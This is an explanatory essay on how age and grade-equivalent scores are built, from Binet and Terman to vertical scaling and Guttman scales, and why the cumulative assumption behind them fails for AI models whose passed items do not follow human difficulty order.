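# The cumulative assumption behind age and grade scales, and why AI breaks it

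## What it means to say that someone performs at an age or grade level

An age or grade level describes a test result by naming the people who typically get that result. A child with "a mental age of eight" has done as well on a set of tasks as the typical eight-year-old, whatever the child's own age. A pupil who reads "at a fifth-grade level" has done as well on a reading test as the typical American fifth-grader, who is ten or eleven. Psychologists have used such labels since the early twentieth century, when Alfred Binet sorted tasks by the age at which children usually manage them. Researchers began to apply them to computer programs in the 1960s, and the heads of AI companies now use them to describe their products.

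Age and grade levels are appealing because they summarize dozens of separate answers in one short phrase and place the test taker on a scale that every adult has moved through. But the summary is only accurate under the cumulative assumption, which is that test takers who can do the harder tasks can nearly always do the easier ones too. Children roughly meet this assumption, so it is useful to tell a teacher that a new pupil reads at a fifth-grade level. We can only find out whether AI models meet it by examining their answers.

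### Items, difficulty, raw scores and norm groups

An item is one question or task on a test. In the simplest case, the examiner marks it passed or failed, though some tests give partial credit.

The human difficulty of an item is how hard it is for a stated group of people. Test makers usually measure it as the share of that group who fail the item. Difficulty therefore depends on the group as well as the item. For example, reading a clock face is hard for five-year-olds and easy for ten-year-olds.

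The raw score is the number of items passed. It is hard to interpret on its own, since 20 points may be a fine result on one test and a poor one on another. Testers therefore compare it with the results of a norm group. Age and grade are two common ways of choosing this group, and a glossary from the National Academies Press gives test takers "of various ages or grades" as its example. A grade level is a raw score translated into the grade where that score is typical. In the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, a large American testing organisation, a grade-equivalent score of 4.2 means a performance typical of pupils in the second month of fourth grade.

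*Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test* (Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues, 2015) describes how the WPPSI-III, an intelligence test for children between about four and seven, is scored. The examiner adds up the points on each subtest and looks up the sum in a table for children of the same age to get a scaled score between 1 and 19, with 10 as the average. Psychologists and parents use the scaled score and mostly ignore the raw one. The publisher made the tables for the American edition from the results of some 1,700 children.

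### Three claims in one label

In an invented example, a test has eight items, ordered from easiest to hardest for eight-year-olds. Item 1 asks the test taker to count out nine buttons, and item 8 asks for the sum of two fractions. The typical eight-year-old passes five items. A child and an AI model both take the whole test. With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the child's results are 11110100 and the model's are 00101111. Both pass five items, so both would be said to perform at an eight-year-old level, but the only items that both passed are 3 and 6.

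| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-year-olds who fail it | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 55% | 75% | 90% | typically 5 |
| The child | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Both have a raw score of 5, so both get the label "performs at the level of an eight-year-old". Anyone who hears this label will probably believe three things.

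The child and the model both have the same total score as a typical eight-year-old, and strictly speaking, that is all the label means. The ETS glossary defines a grade equivalent in terms of how typical a performance is, without reference to which items the test taker got right.

The child and the model each pass five of the eight items, but not the same five. There are 56 ways to pass five items out of eight, and the label doesn't specify which one occurred. A listener will naturally guess that the test-taker passed the five easiest items and failed the three hardest (11111000). For the child, that guess is right on six of the eight items and wrong only on items 5 and 6, which are neighbours in difficulty. For the model, it is right on two. Tossing a coin for each item would get four right on average, so a listener who interprets the model's score in the ordinary way does worse than one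 who guesses at random.

The child's pattern is not perfectly orderly either. In the 1940s the American sociologist Louis Guttman gave the cumulative assumption an exact form, in which the items a person passed can be worked out from the raw score alone. A child who fails item 5 and passes item 6 violates it, but a slip this small makes the label only slightly less accurate.

Finally, the listener assumes the person can do easier tasks that weren't tested. Examiners make the same assumption to save time. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cognitive Age Alignment in Interactive AI Agents*, built a set of web tasks modelled on the Wechsler intelligence scale for children and kept its rules for where to begin. Under these rules, an older test taker starts partway through each subtest, at an item chosen by age, and goes back to the easier items only after failing the first two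 questions.

Suppose an examiner applies that rule to the eight-item test, starting at item 5 and counting the four items below it as passed. Of the remaining four, the child passes only item 6, so the raw score is 5, the same as on the full test but in half the time. The model passes items 5 to 8, so its raw score is 8 out of 8, even though it cannot count out nine buttons. Three of its four credited passes are for items it failed on the full test.

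Most of the tasks that people assume someone at a given age or grade level can do are not on any test. The ETS glossary gives two examples of "claims", the statements about a test taker that a score is supposed to support. The general one is that the test taker can read at the second grade level, and the specific one is that the test taker can decode initial consonants. Few teachers who had been told that a pupil reads at the second grade level would check that the pupil can decode initial consonants or hold a book the right way up. The label is useful in practice mostly because people can expect many abilities from it that nobody has checked.

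So a teacher who relied on the label would make few mistakes about the child. For the model, the label gives the correct total score but is misleading about nearly everything else.

### Age and grade labels on AI systems

People who assign an AI system an age or grade level have meant different things by it. Some based the level on an actual test and norm group. In 1964 Thomas Evans presented a program that solved visual analogy puzzles from an IQ test, and he compared its results with those of school pupils. Ohlsson and colleagues recount that the program scored between just below the median ninth-grader and just above the median twelfth-grader, depending on the version. Evans had written it only for that kind of puzzle, so the grades described only how well it solved them.

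Ohlsson and colleagues gave the verbal part of the WPPSI-III to ConceptNet 4, an MIT database of everyday knowledge built largely from statements that web users had typed in, such as that a fawn is a deer. They wrote short programs to turn each test question into a query. Because a program has no age, they had to assume one to use the test's scoring tables. The same answers gave a verbal IQ of 100, which is average, at an assumed age of four, but 88 at five and 72 at seven. A preliminary report from 2013 was titled "Verbal IQ of a Four-Year Old Achieved by an AI System".

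The 2015 paper is more careful. It offers the IQ as an objective yardstick for comparing AI systems, but denies that ConceptNet has the verbal abilities of a four-year-old, because its scores varied widely between subtests. On the four-year-olds' table, ConceptNet scored 13 for vocabulary and for finding what two things have in common, 10 for general information, and 7 for guessing a word from clues and for comprehension, the subtest closest to common sense. Its IQ, which was average for a four-year-old, came from adding a 10, a 7 and a 13. The test's rules allow some choice of subtests, and the three best would have put ConceptNet at the 79th percentile of four-year-olds, the three worst at the 21st. Its mistakes were also unlike a child's. Given three clues to the word "lion", the last of which was that it is a big yellowish-brown cat, the system ranked "dog" first and "farm" second. In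 the terms used above, the paper claims that the total matches and warns readers against assuming the rest.

Comparisons with actual children have become more common since. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that most of the leading models tested on BabyVision, a set of picture puzzles also given to children, scored below the average three-year-old. Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) ask "Is Your VLM Smarter Than a 5th Grader?" in the subtitle of *LEVANTE-bench*. A VLM is a vision-language model, which handles pictures as well as text. Using data from 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany, they measured separately how many items a model gets right, whether the items that are hard for children are also hard for the model, and whether the model picks the same wrong answers as children. A model could do well on one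 of these measures and badly on another. They note that most earlier benchmarks measured only overall accuracy.

Shen and colleagues use age differently, as a target. They asked whether an AI agent told to behave like a child of a given age would do so, with that child's vocabulary, memory span and typical errors. This matters in practice because a tutor that reasons like an adult may be right and still be of no use to a seven-year-old. An agent "at age seven" in this sense can hold back the abilities a seven-year-old lacks, so the label doesn't indicate the most it can do.

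The best-known labels of recent years come from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He described OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) as roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 (2020) as an elementary schooler, and GPT-4 (2023) as a smart high schooler. He did not base these labels on a test with a norm group. He meant that what impressed people about each model would have been impressive in a child of that age, such as a few plausible sentences in a row from GPT-2, or some basic poetry and very simple code from GPT-3.

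Aschenbrenner called the analogy highly imperfect. He said GPT-2 could barely count to five. He acknowledged that GPT-4 was "somewhat uneven", far better than smart high schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others, but he attributed most of the gaps to fixable limits in how people were using the model. He could support the GPT-4 comparison with test results, because the model beat the large majority of high schoolers on the SAT and advanced placement exams. He also used the grades to measure progress, noting that the models had gone from preschooler to high schooler in four years and predicting another jump of the same size by 2027.

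In August 2025, at a press briefing the day before the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman compared GPT-3 to a high school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to "a PhD-level expert", as quoted in BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. He said he was describing how it felt to talk to each model. The company's own announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), left out the reference to feeling and used the phrase "expert-level intelligence". A month earlier, Elon Musk had gone further and made a claim about every task, calling the newest version of Grok, his own company's chatbot, "better than PhD level in everything", according to the BBC report.

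Aschenbrenner and Altman assigned different grade levels to some of the same models. Aschenbrenner put GPT-3 at the elementary school level and GPT-4 at the high school level, while Altman put them at the high school and college levels. With a norm table, one of them could have shown that the other was wrong. Without one, they were only reporting impressions, and both may have been sincere.

The habit has continued in 2026. In February, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that the models had gone from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student and were beginning to do PhD-level and professional work, with code already beyond that. Patel had asked what had changed in three years, and Amodei used the grades to say that progress had been about as fast as he expected, though he added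 that the frontier was "a little bit uneven". By November, Altman was comparing the models with top scientists instead of students, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *AI models mostly smarter than top scientists, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026).

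## How passed test items become a mental age

In 1905 the Paris schools were preparing to open special classes for children who could not follow ordinary lessons, and someone had to decide which children belonged in them. Alfred Binet and the physician Théodore Simon examined a questionnaire that their contemporaries Blin and Damaye had drawn up for such cases. Its topics ranged from the parts of the body to military service, and the examiner marked each from 0 to 5. Binet and Simon objected that a total of 36, for example, did not show whether a child understood abstract ideas or how far he was behind other children of his age.

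Binet and Simon's first scale was a list of 30 short tasks in rough order of difficulty. The first was to follow a lighted match with the eyes, and a slightly later one was to tell chocolate from wood. A child's place on the list showed how far he had got. Binet and Simon warned that the scale ranked children and did not measure intelligence in the way that a ruler measures length. They did not divide the list into ages until the second version, in 1908.

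### Assigning an item to an age

For their 1908 scale, Binet and Simon tried out their items, which they called "tests", on children in Paris schools, mostly from working-class families. They then sorted the items by age, from 3 to 13. In one item for age five, the examiner cuts a rectangular card along the diagonal and asks the child to put the two triangles back together. Only a third of the four-year-olds managed it, while hardly one in twelve five-year-olds failed.

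Some tasks appeared at several age levels. In one, children looked at a picture of two people asleep on a bench. A child at the three-year level named what was there ("a man, a woman, a bench"), one at the seven-year level described what the people were doing, and one at the twelve-year level explained that they were poor and had no home to go to.

Binet usually placed an item at the age where about two thirds to three quarters of children passed it. A cut-off of half would have made the scale too hard for the average eight-year-old to get a mental age of eight. Suppose there are six items for each year, and children who have just turned eight pass 90% of the year-7 items, 67% of the year-8 items, 33% of the year-9 items and 10% of the year-10 items. On average they miss 2.6 items at or below their own age and pass 2.6 above it, so their average mental age is eight.

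Binet and Simon dropped many items. They had first tried a puzzle with ten pieces, but a child who happened to join the first two or three correctly could easily guess the rest, and success sometimes had nothing to do with age. They also rejected items if the share of children passing barely rose from one age to the next, or if children known to be bright did no better than children of the same age known to be dull. In the 1911 revision they removed reading and dictation because these depended too much on school. They also removed knowing one's own age and reciting the days of the week, because a child may have picked these up from parents or friends.

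### From passes and failures to a single age

If every child passed all the items up to some point and failed all the items after it, that point would be the child's mental age and nobody would need a scoring rule. Binet and Simon looked for an order of items that would produce this pattern in all children, but reported in 1908 that they had never found one and did not believe one existed. For instance, ten nine-year-olds gave 44 correct answers out of 50 to the nine-year items and 36 out of 50 to the ten-year items, and they did not all fail the same ones. Binet and Simon attributed this to differences between children in memory and other abilities, and to lapses of attention.

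Binet and Simon therefore needed a rule for turning passed items into a level. Under their 1908 rule, a child's level was the highest age at which he passed all the items or all but one, plus a year for every five items he passed above that age. In their example, nine-year-old Jean fails two of the nine-year items and two of the ten-year items, which puts him at level eight. He has also passed three items at each of those two higher ages, six in all, so he gains a year and his final level is nine. Binet and Simon called such a rule arbitrary and said a different one might have given quite different results.

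The rule placed nearly every child. One of the few exceptions was a girl of six who failed two of the four-year items, four of the five-year items and five of the six-year items. Her memory was extremely weak, and she could not correctly repeat sentences or strings of digits. Binet and Simon wrote that they would not know where to place her unless they put her at three. They noted that such exceptions usually occurred in abnormal cases.

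The 1911 scale had 54 items, five for almost every age, and each pass above the child's base level added a fifth of a year to the child's mental age. The scale was still too easy at the young end and too hard at the old end, so the average five-year-old scored nearly six and the average twelve-year-old about eleven.

Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, set out to correct this for American children in his 1916 revision. His team tested about 1,000 children, all within two months of a birthday. Over three rounds, he moved items to higher or lower ages, or made them easier or harder to pass, until the median child of each age had a mental age equal to their actual age. Only 19 of Binet's 54 items stayed at their original age.

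Terman also checked each item against the scale as a whole. He divided the children of each age into three groups by their overall result, and dropped an item if the top group did not pass it clearly more often than the bottom group. This made the scale fit the cumulative assumption better, because it removed items that children passed or failed regardless of their general level. But the check covered only the children Terman tested, so even an item that passed easily might not track general level in a different kind of test taker.

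The finished scale has six items for each year from 3 to 10, and each item is worth two months of mental age. There is no group for year 11, so the eight items for year 12 are worth three months each. Items are worth four months each in the group for age 14, five in the "average adult" group and six in the "superior adult" group.

Testing a child on every item would take too long, so Terman's examiners normally began with the group of items just below the child's age. If the child failed any of them, the examiners went back a year at a time until the child passed a whole group. This was the basal year, and the child got credit for all the years up to it, which Terman's worked examples list as "credit presupposed". The examiners then went up the scale until the child failed a whole group, called the ceiling, where they stopped and counted everything harder as failed. The mental age was the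 basal year plus the months earned between the basal year and the ceiling.

One of the "ten commandments" in Terman's (1920) *Condensed Guide for the Stanford Revision of the Binet-Simon Intelligence Tests* was that an examination include at least one year level with no failures and one with no successes. Terman told examiners who were short of time to use fewer items from each year level rather than cover fewer levels.

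### A child and a model under Terman's rule

Terman told examiners to expect passes and failures to mix over three or four years of the scale, with the passes tapering off. The table below shows an invented child who fits that description and a hypothetical AI model that does not. Both pass everything below year 5 and nothing above year 10.

| Items passed | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 8 | Year 9 | Year 10 | Year 12 |
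|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The child | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 8 |
| The model | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 |

The child's basal year is 7. Four passes in year 8 add eight months and two in year 9 add four, which makes a mental age of 8 years 0 months. The result is the same wherever the examiner starts. An examiner who starts at year 5 works upward through two more years of passes to reach the basal year. If the examiner starts at year 9, the child fails four items, so the examiner goes back to year 8 and then to year 7.

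Real children are less consistent, but one unexpected failure changes the result little. Suppose this child had failed one item in year 6. An examiner who started at year 7 would not give that item and would still report 8 years 0 months. One who started at year 5 would take year 5 as the basal year and report 7 years 10 months. The results differ by two months, the value of the failed item.

The model's mental age depends on where the examiner starts. An examiner who starts at year 5 finds six passes there, two in year 6 and none in year 7, and stops. The mental age is 5 years 4 months. An examiner who starts at year 9 finds six passes, so year 9 becomes the basal year. Year 10 adds another twelve months, the model fails everything in year 12, and the mental age is 10 years 0 months. Both examiners followed the 1920 guide by covering a year with no failures and a year with no successes,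 but their results are four years and eight months apart.

A third examiner gives the model every item and gets a mental age of 7 years 10 months. The first examiner never reached the 15 items that the model passes in years 8 to 10, and so left out 30 months. The second gave credit for 13 items that the model fails in years 6 to 8, and so wrongly added 26 months.

The child's result hardly depends on the starting point because of the cumulative assumption. If passes give way to failures only once on the way up, there is one stretch of mixed results, and every examiner who follows the rules measures it. The model has two such stretches, one around year 6 and another between years 10 and 12, and examiners report whichever one they reach first. Terman knew this could happen on a small scale. He wrote that once in a great while a child fails several items of one year and passes most of the next,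 and he attributed this to uneven intelligence or unusual experience. He also warned that the passes of children with mental disabilities are more widely scattered and that these children need especially thorough testing.

The rule for where to begin can't settle the matter either, because it depends on the test taker's age, and a model has no age. Ohlsson and colleagues had the same problem with ConceptNet and had to assume an age for it before they could look up its score.

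The third examiner tests every item, which removes the effect of the starting point, but the resulting mental age still doesn't show which items the test taker passed. One of the imaginary children Terman used to explain his method passes 6, 5, 3, 2 and 1 items in years 6 to 10, for a total of 17 passes and a mental age of 7 years 10 months. The model passes 2, 0, 3, 6 and 6 items in the same years, which is also 17 passes.

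### From mental age to standing within an age group

A mental age is hard to interpret without the child's real age. A ten-year-old who is a year behind is a little below average, while a three-year-old who is a year behind is far below it. In *The Psychological Methods of Testing Intelligence*, finished in October 1912 and published in English in 1914, the German psychologist William Stern proposed dividing mental age by real age to get an intelligence quotient, or IQ. He explained in *The Theory of the Constancy of Intelligence* (1925) that he had wanted a figure that would stay the same for a person as their performance improved with age. A mental age equal to the real age gives a quotient of 1, which Terman wrote as 100. On that scale, the ten-year-old has an IQ of 90 and the three-year-old an IQ of 67.

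Any error in the mental age carries over into the quotient. If someone treated the hypothetical model as an eight-year-old, the three examinations would give it IQs of 67, 125 and 98. In Terman's 1916 classification, these are "definite feeble-mindedness", "very superior intelligence" and normal intelligence.

Average results on these tests stopped rising in the middle teens, so dividing mental age by real age would have lowered adults' IQs every year. Terman therefore counted anyone over sixteen as sixteen. A man of 60 with a mental age of 12 then had an IQ of 75, the same as a youth of 18 with that mental age. Terman admitted in his 1920 guide that results from army testing suggested a lower figure, but he kept sixteen until someone had tested a fair sample of adults.

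By 1926 L. L. Thurstone of the University of Chicago was a determined critic of the whole idea. In *The Mental Age Concept*, he pointed out that psychologists were using two definitions without always noticing. By the usual one, the mental age for a score is the age at which that score is the average. By the other, it is the average age of the people who get that score. The two give different numbers unless score and age are perfectly correlated. If eight-year-olds pass 36 items on average, then 36 passes mean a mental age of eight by the first definition. But the people who pass exactly 36 items also include bright six-year-olds and slow eleven-year-olds, so their average age need not be eight.

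Neither definition works for adults. If 16-year-olds and 40-year-olds have the same average score, that score corresponds to a mental age of 16, of 40 and of every age in between. A higher score corresponds to no mental age, because no age group averages that much. Yet Terman's scale went up to 19.5, because he had assigned months of mental age to the adult items. Thurstone also recalled the claim that the average American adult had a mental age of 12 or 13. The journalist Walter Lippmann had ridiculed it, arguing that the army's results from adults were as good a basis for the norms as a few hundred tests of schoolchildren.

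Thurstone wanted to drop mental age and the quotient, and to compare people with others of their own age instead. A child might be at the 70th percentile for eight-year-olds, meaning that 70% of them do less well. The examiner could give the child's distance from the average in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. Anyone who still wanted the old kind of comparison could add that the child would be at the 50th percentile for ten-year-olds.

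Test makers eventually did what he recommended. David Wechsler used such scores in his 1939 intelligence test for adults, and the Stanford-Binet, the successor to Terman's scale, dropped the ratio in 1960. The scores are still called intelligence quotients, although they are no longer calculated by division. On Wechsler's tests, the average for each age group is 100 and the standard deviation is 15 points, so an IQ of 115 is higher than about 84% of people of the same age.

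This solved the problem of adults but left the cumulative assumption in place. A percentile compares a person's total with other people's totals, and examiners still arrive at that total without giving every item. The Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children still has the starting rule that Shen and colleagues kept for their web tasks. For instance, a ten-year-old who starts at the ninth item and earns full marks on it and the next one gets credit for the first eight items without being tested on them. Under the scale's stopping rule, the examiner stops after a set number of zero scores in a row and counts every remaining item as zero.

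## How a raw score becomes an age or grade equivalent

Terman had to assign every item to an age before he could work out anyone's mental age. Later test makers found a way to get an age or grade from the total score alone. They give the whole test to children of several ages or grades, find each group's median raw score, and look up which median a new test taker's score matches. The publisher HMH explains in its glossary that a child with an age equivalent of 7-5 got the same score as the average child of seven years and five months.

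### Medians and the gaps between them

Suppose a publisher writes a 50-item test for fourth grade and gives it to pupils in grades 3 to 9 at the start of the school year. These medians are invented:

| Grade | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median raw score | 24 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 42 | 44 | 45 |

A pupil with 30 correct answers gets a grade equivalent of 4.0. No grade has a median of 32, so the publisher interpolates. A score of 32 is halfway between the medians of grades 4 and 5, so its grade equivalent is 4 + (32 − 30)/(34 − 30) = 4.5. The digit after the point is the month, as in the ETS glossary's 4.2. A school year has ten months, according to Central Rivers AEA's *What is a Grade Equivalent Score?* (2017). Nobody in the invented norm group took the test in mid-year, so the 4.5 depends on the assumption that pupils improve at a steady rate from one autumn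 to the next.

Publishers often test fewer grades than this. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes the usual practice, in which third- and fifth-graders also take the fourth-grade test and the publisher draws a trend line through the results. Grade equivalents beyond those grades are extrapolated. With only the first three medians, a publisher might assume that pupils keep gaining four points a year and give a score of 45 a grade equivalent of about 7.8. The results of the ninth-graders who took the test show that the grade equivalent should be 9.0.

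Extrapolation is common even in large testing programmes. McBride and Wise's *Developing a Vertical Scale for the Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test* (2001) describes how the makers of the Iowa Tests of Basic Skills, a long-running American school test, took the medians for grades 3 to 8 from real pupils and estimated those for grades 1, 2 and 9 to 12. The British publisher CEM explains in *What are the minimum and maximum age equivalent scores* that a pupil can get a reading age far above the age of the oldest child tested. CEM suggests treating a reading age of 16 as a very good score for the child's age, not as evidence that the child reads like a typical sixteen-year-old.

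The medians also get closer together in higher grades, as pupils master more of what a fourth-grade test covers. In the example, a third-grader needs six more correct answers to raise their grade equivalent by one grade, while an eighth-grader needs one. Pearson's *Interpretation problems of age and grade equivalents* gives real figures from the PPVT-III, a vocabulary test. Going from 50 to 55 points raises the age equivalent by four months, from 4 years 0 months to 4 years 4 months. Going from 165 to 170 raises it by 22 months, from 16 years 4 months to 18 years 2 months. Some publishers stop reporting equivalents before this happens. The OWLS test of written expression has no age equivalents after age 12 and no grade equivalents after grade 6.

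Ordinary measurement error therefore affects grade equivalents much more at some points on the scale than at others. Echternacht (1989), in *Interpreting Test Scores for Compensatory Education Students*, put the standard error of most school tests at about 2.5 raw points, so a pupil's scores will fall within a ten-point range about 95% of the time. For a pupil scoring around 32 in the example, that range runs from grade 3.5 to about 5.8, while for one scoring around 43 it runs from grade 6.0 to past the end of the table.

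### What a fourth-grader's 7.5 means

A fourth-grader who gets 43 of the 50 items right has a grade equivalent of 7.5. This means the child got as many fourth-grade items right as a typical seventh-grader would in the middle of the year. Parents may well conclude that the child can do seventh-grade work, which the test didn't cover. If it was a mathematics test, the typical seventh-grader has probably also studied ratios and negative numbers, which the fourth-grader may never have seen. If the publisher tested only grades 3 to 5, the 7.5 is an extrapolation, because no seventh-grader took the test.

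Schools teach new math topics every year, and a bright nine-year-old usually hasn't had the later lessons. The parents' conclusion would be reasonable if mathematical skill grew along a single line, so that any two people who did equally well on fourth-grade items also did equally well on harder ones.

People also misunderstand scores at the lower end. Echternacht points out that when school staff say a pupil is "at grade level", they usually mean that the pupil can keep up with the class. In testing, the phrase means the 50th percentile, so about half of the norm group is below grade level by definition, however much it has learned. He suggests treating the 23rd to the 77th percentile as average, which can be a wide band in grade equivalents. Plante and Anderson, in *TILLS Frequently Asked Question*, explain why a language and literacy test that Plante co-wrote doesn't report these scores,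 and note that by seventh or eighth grade the average range can extend from about grade 5 to grade 10. An eighth-grader "reading at a fifth-grade level" may therefore be within the average range for eighth grade.

The level also depends on the test. David Reinking and Peter Smagorinsky, two retired professors who study reading, complained in a June 2026 newspaper article that American debates about schools treat grade level as a precise measurement. They wrote that a pupil who tests at fourth grade in one state may test at third or fifth grade after moving to another.

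### Professional advice and continued use

In 1981 the International Reading Association passed a resolution urging those who give standardized reading tests to "abandon the practice of using grade equivalents". MetaMetrics' *The Hippocratic Oath and Grade Equivalents* quotes the resolution and lists the 1985 edition of the joint testing standards among the works that document misconceptions about these scores. MetaMetrics sells a competing reading scale, but publishers of grade equivalents tell their own customers much the same thing as the resolution. Three American associations of education researchers, psychologists and measurement specialists (AERA, APA and NCME) publish the joint standards, *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, now in their 2014 edition. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, cites that edition for the general principle that testers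 should report scores in ways that encourage correct interpretations and discourage wrong ones. Reporting a fourth-grader's score as 7.5 fits that principle poorly because the most natural interpretation of the number is wrong.

Pearson advises against using age or grade equivalents for diagnosis or placement. It cites a 1981 article in which the psychologist Cecil Reynolds called it a fallacy to diagnose reading disorders in children because they were two years below grade level. Shepard explains in *An Evaluation of the Regression Discrepancy Method* that grade equivalents spread out more in the higher grades, so a fixed cut-off catches more and more children even if their ability to learn has not changed. Suppose the standard deviation is one grade in grade 3 and two grades in grade 8, and the scores follow a bell curve. The two-year rule would then pick out about 2% of third-graders and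 16% of eighth-graders. Shepard adds that such rules mostly find slow learners and miss bright children who have trouble with one subject.

Schools still use the scores largely because they seem easy to understand. Publishers still supply them, and school districts explain them to parents in leaflets such as Grosse Pointe Public Schools' *Understanding Grade Equivalents and Other Standardized Test Scores*. Their apparent simplicity also causes confusion, and Riverside Insights' *WJ IV™- Age and Grade Equivalents vs. Standard Scores and Percentile Ranks* explains to users of the Woodcock-Johnson tests why a person can have the same grade equivalent on two tests but different percentiles. The grade equivalent depends only on the average of each grade, while the percentile also depends on how widely scores spread around that average.

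Researchers have a better reason for keeping them, because a child who learns at the usual rate keeps the same standard score, such as an IQ, year after year. *Sensitivity and Expected Change of Commonly Used Social Communication Measures*, a study of young autistic children, found that standard scores changed on average about half as much as age equivalents, and recommends reporting both. In *Which Score for What?*, Farmer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of score from the Stanford-Binet, using data from two long-term studies of people with rare genetic conditions. They concluded that the ability score, which places a person on a continuous scale without reference to an age group, was the most valid for following one person's progress.

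### Linking the tests of different grades

Test makers can use a method called vertical scaling to build a similar scale for a whole series of school tests, so that a score means the same whichever grade's test the pupil took. *Scaling* (Tong and Kolen, 2010) describes the most common design, in which the pupils of each grade take their own test, but the tests of neighbouring grades share some items. The test makers use the shared items to place grade 7 on the scale of grade 6, and then grade 6 on the scale of grade 5.

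Thurstone, the critic of mental age, worked out one way to do this in 1925. Suppose 50% of fifth-graders and 69% of sixth-graders pass a shared item. On a bell curve, those percentages are half a standard deviation apart. If the other shared items show the same gap, and scores are equally spread out in both grades, the average sixth-grader is half a standard deviation ahead of the average fifth-grader. If the items shared by grades 6 and 7 show a gap of 0.4, the average seventh-grader is 0.9 standard deviations ahead of the average fifth-grader, even though those two grades had no items in common. Most vertical scales today instead use item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty and each pupil's ability from all the answers.

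A vertical scale solves several of the problems above. The fourth-grader with 43 correct answers can take a harder test and get a score on the same scale. Schools can also compare how much two pupils have learned in a year. One more correct answer no longer adds a whole grade just because two medians are close together.

The results still depend on how the developers built the scale. With Thurstone's method, the spread of scores within a grade usually widens in higher grades. Tong and Kolen report that with item response theory, it often shrinks or changes irregularly. So the choice of method can determine whether weaker pupils seem to be falling behind or catching up. The makers of the Iowa tests decided in advance that yearly growth should slow down and the spread should widen, and designed the scale to match. The results also depend on what schools teach. Moses gives the example of whole-number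 division. If schools teach it in grades 3 and 4, pupils in those grades will improve at it more than fifth- and sixth-graders. He cites descriptions of vertical scales as a "folding ruler" and a "ruler that bends", and says scores from tests at different levels are not interchangeable.

Vertical scaling also keeps the cumulative assumption, which becomes explicit when testers describe what pupils at a given score can do. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a survey of American pupils, testers match a multiple-choice item to the score at which pupils have a 74% chance of getting it right, or 65% for questions that pupils answer in their own words. These percentages are close to the two thirds to three quarters that Binet used to assign items to ages. Experts then describe the skills at each chosen score, assuming that pupils who reach it also have all the skills described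 at lower scores. Moses notes that critics have questioned whether such descriptions help people interpret scores.

### The grade level of a text

Texts have grade levels too, but these come from readability formulas. One of the best known is the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which J. Peter Kincaid and colleagues developed for the US Navy in 1975:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

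The Flesch-Kincaid formula gives a grade of 5.6 to a leaflet that averages 12 words per sentence and 1.4 syllables per word. The grade estimates the reading ability needed to understand the leaflet, based only on the length of its words and sentences. Reversing the word order of every sentence would not change the grade, even though it would make the leaflet unreadable.

A reader's grade level comes from the reader's answers on a test. It is easy to confuse with a text's grade level because people use the same words for both, especially when talking about chatbots, which produce text as well as answer questions. A chatbot that writes "at a fifth-grade level" uses fairly short words and sentences, but this doesn't tell us whether it would pass the items that fifth-graders pass.

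### What the conversion discards

There are about 18 trillion ways to get 32 items right out of 50, and they all convert to a grade equivalent of 4.5. This does little harm to pupils like those in the norm group, because their totals are a good guide to which items they passed.

The total is a worse guide the more a test taker's pattern of answers differs from the norm group's. *The Down Syndrome Profile Emerges Gradually Across Early Development* discusses this problem with the Mullen Scales, a test for young children whose norms did not include neurodivergent children. Researchers often use age equivalents for children with Down syndrome because many of them get the lowest possible standard score, which hides the differences between them. But a child with Down syndrome who has an age equivalent of 24 months in language comprehension may fail some tasks that typical children that age pass,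 and pass others that those children fail. The child may also use different abilities to solve the same task. Someone planning lessons for this child would need to know which tasks the child passed, which the age equivalent doesn't show.

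## The formal condition and how departures from it are counted

A total can replace the full list of answers without losing information only if the total determines the list. Louis Guttman stated this condition in a 1944 article and developed it in 1950, in the fourth volume of *The American Soldier*. In a Guttman scale, everyone who passes an item also passes every easier item.

The invented eight-item test from the first section allows 256 patterns of passes and failures. If the test were a Guttman scale, only nine of them would ever occur, one for each raw score:

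| Raw score | Answers to items 1 to 8 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 11111111 |
| 7 | 11111110 |
| 6 | 11111100 |
| 5 | 11111000 |
| 4 | 11110000 |
| 3 | 11100000 |
| 2 | 11000000 |
| 1 | 10000000 |
| 0 | 00000000 |

The passes form a triangle with no failures inside it. Whether real answers have this shape depends on the people as well as the items. The same eight items might form a Guttman scale for children in one school system but not in another where teachers cover the topics in a different order.

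The statistics that test makers most often report don't check for this shape. Van Schuur (2003), in *Mokken Scale Analysis*, invents a survey of 100 people about six political activities. Half vote for sheriff, ten go to party meetings and two run for office, and the answers form a perfect Guttman scale. Yet a factor analysis, which looks for groups of items that vary together, splits the six activities into voting and party work. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of a test's reliability, rises from 0.84 to 0.98 if the researcher drops the three rare activities. Both methods treat the items as equally common, but the items on a cumulative scale must differ in how common they are. A publisher's high reliability figure is therefore not evidence that its test is cumulative.

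### Guttman errors and reproducibility

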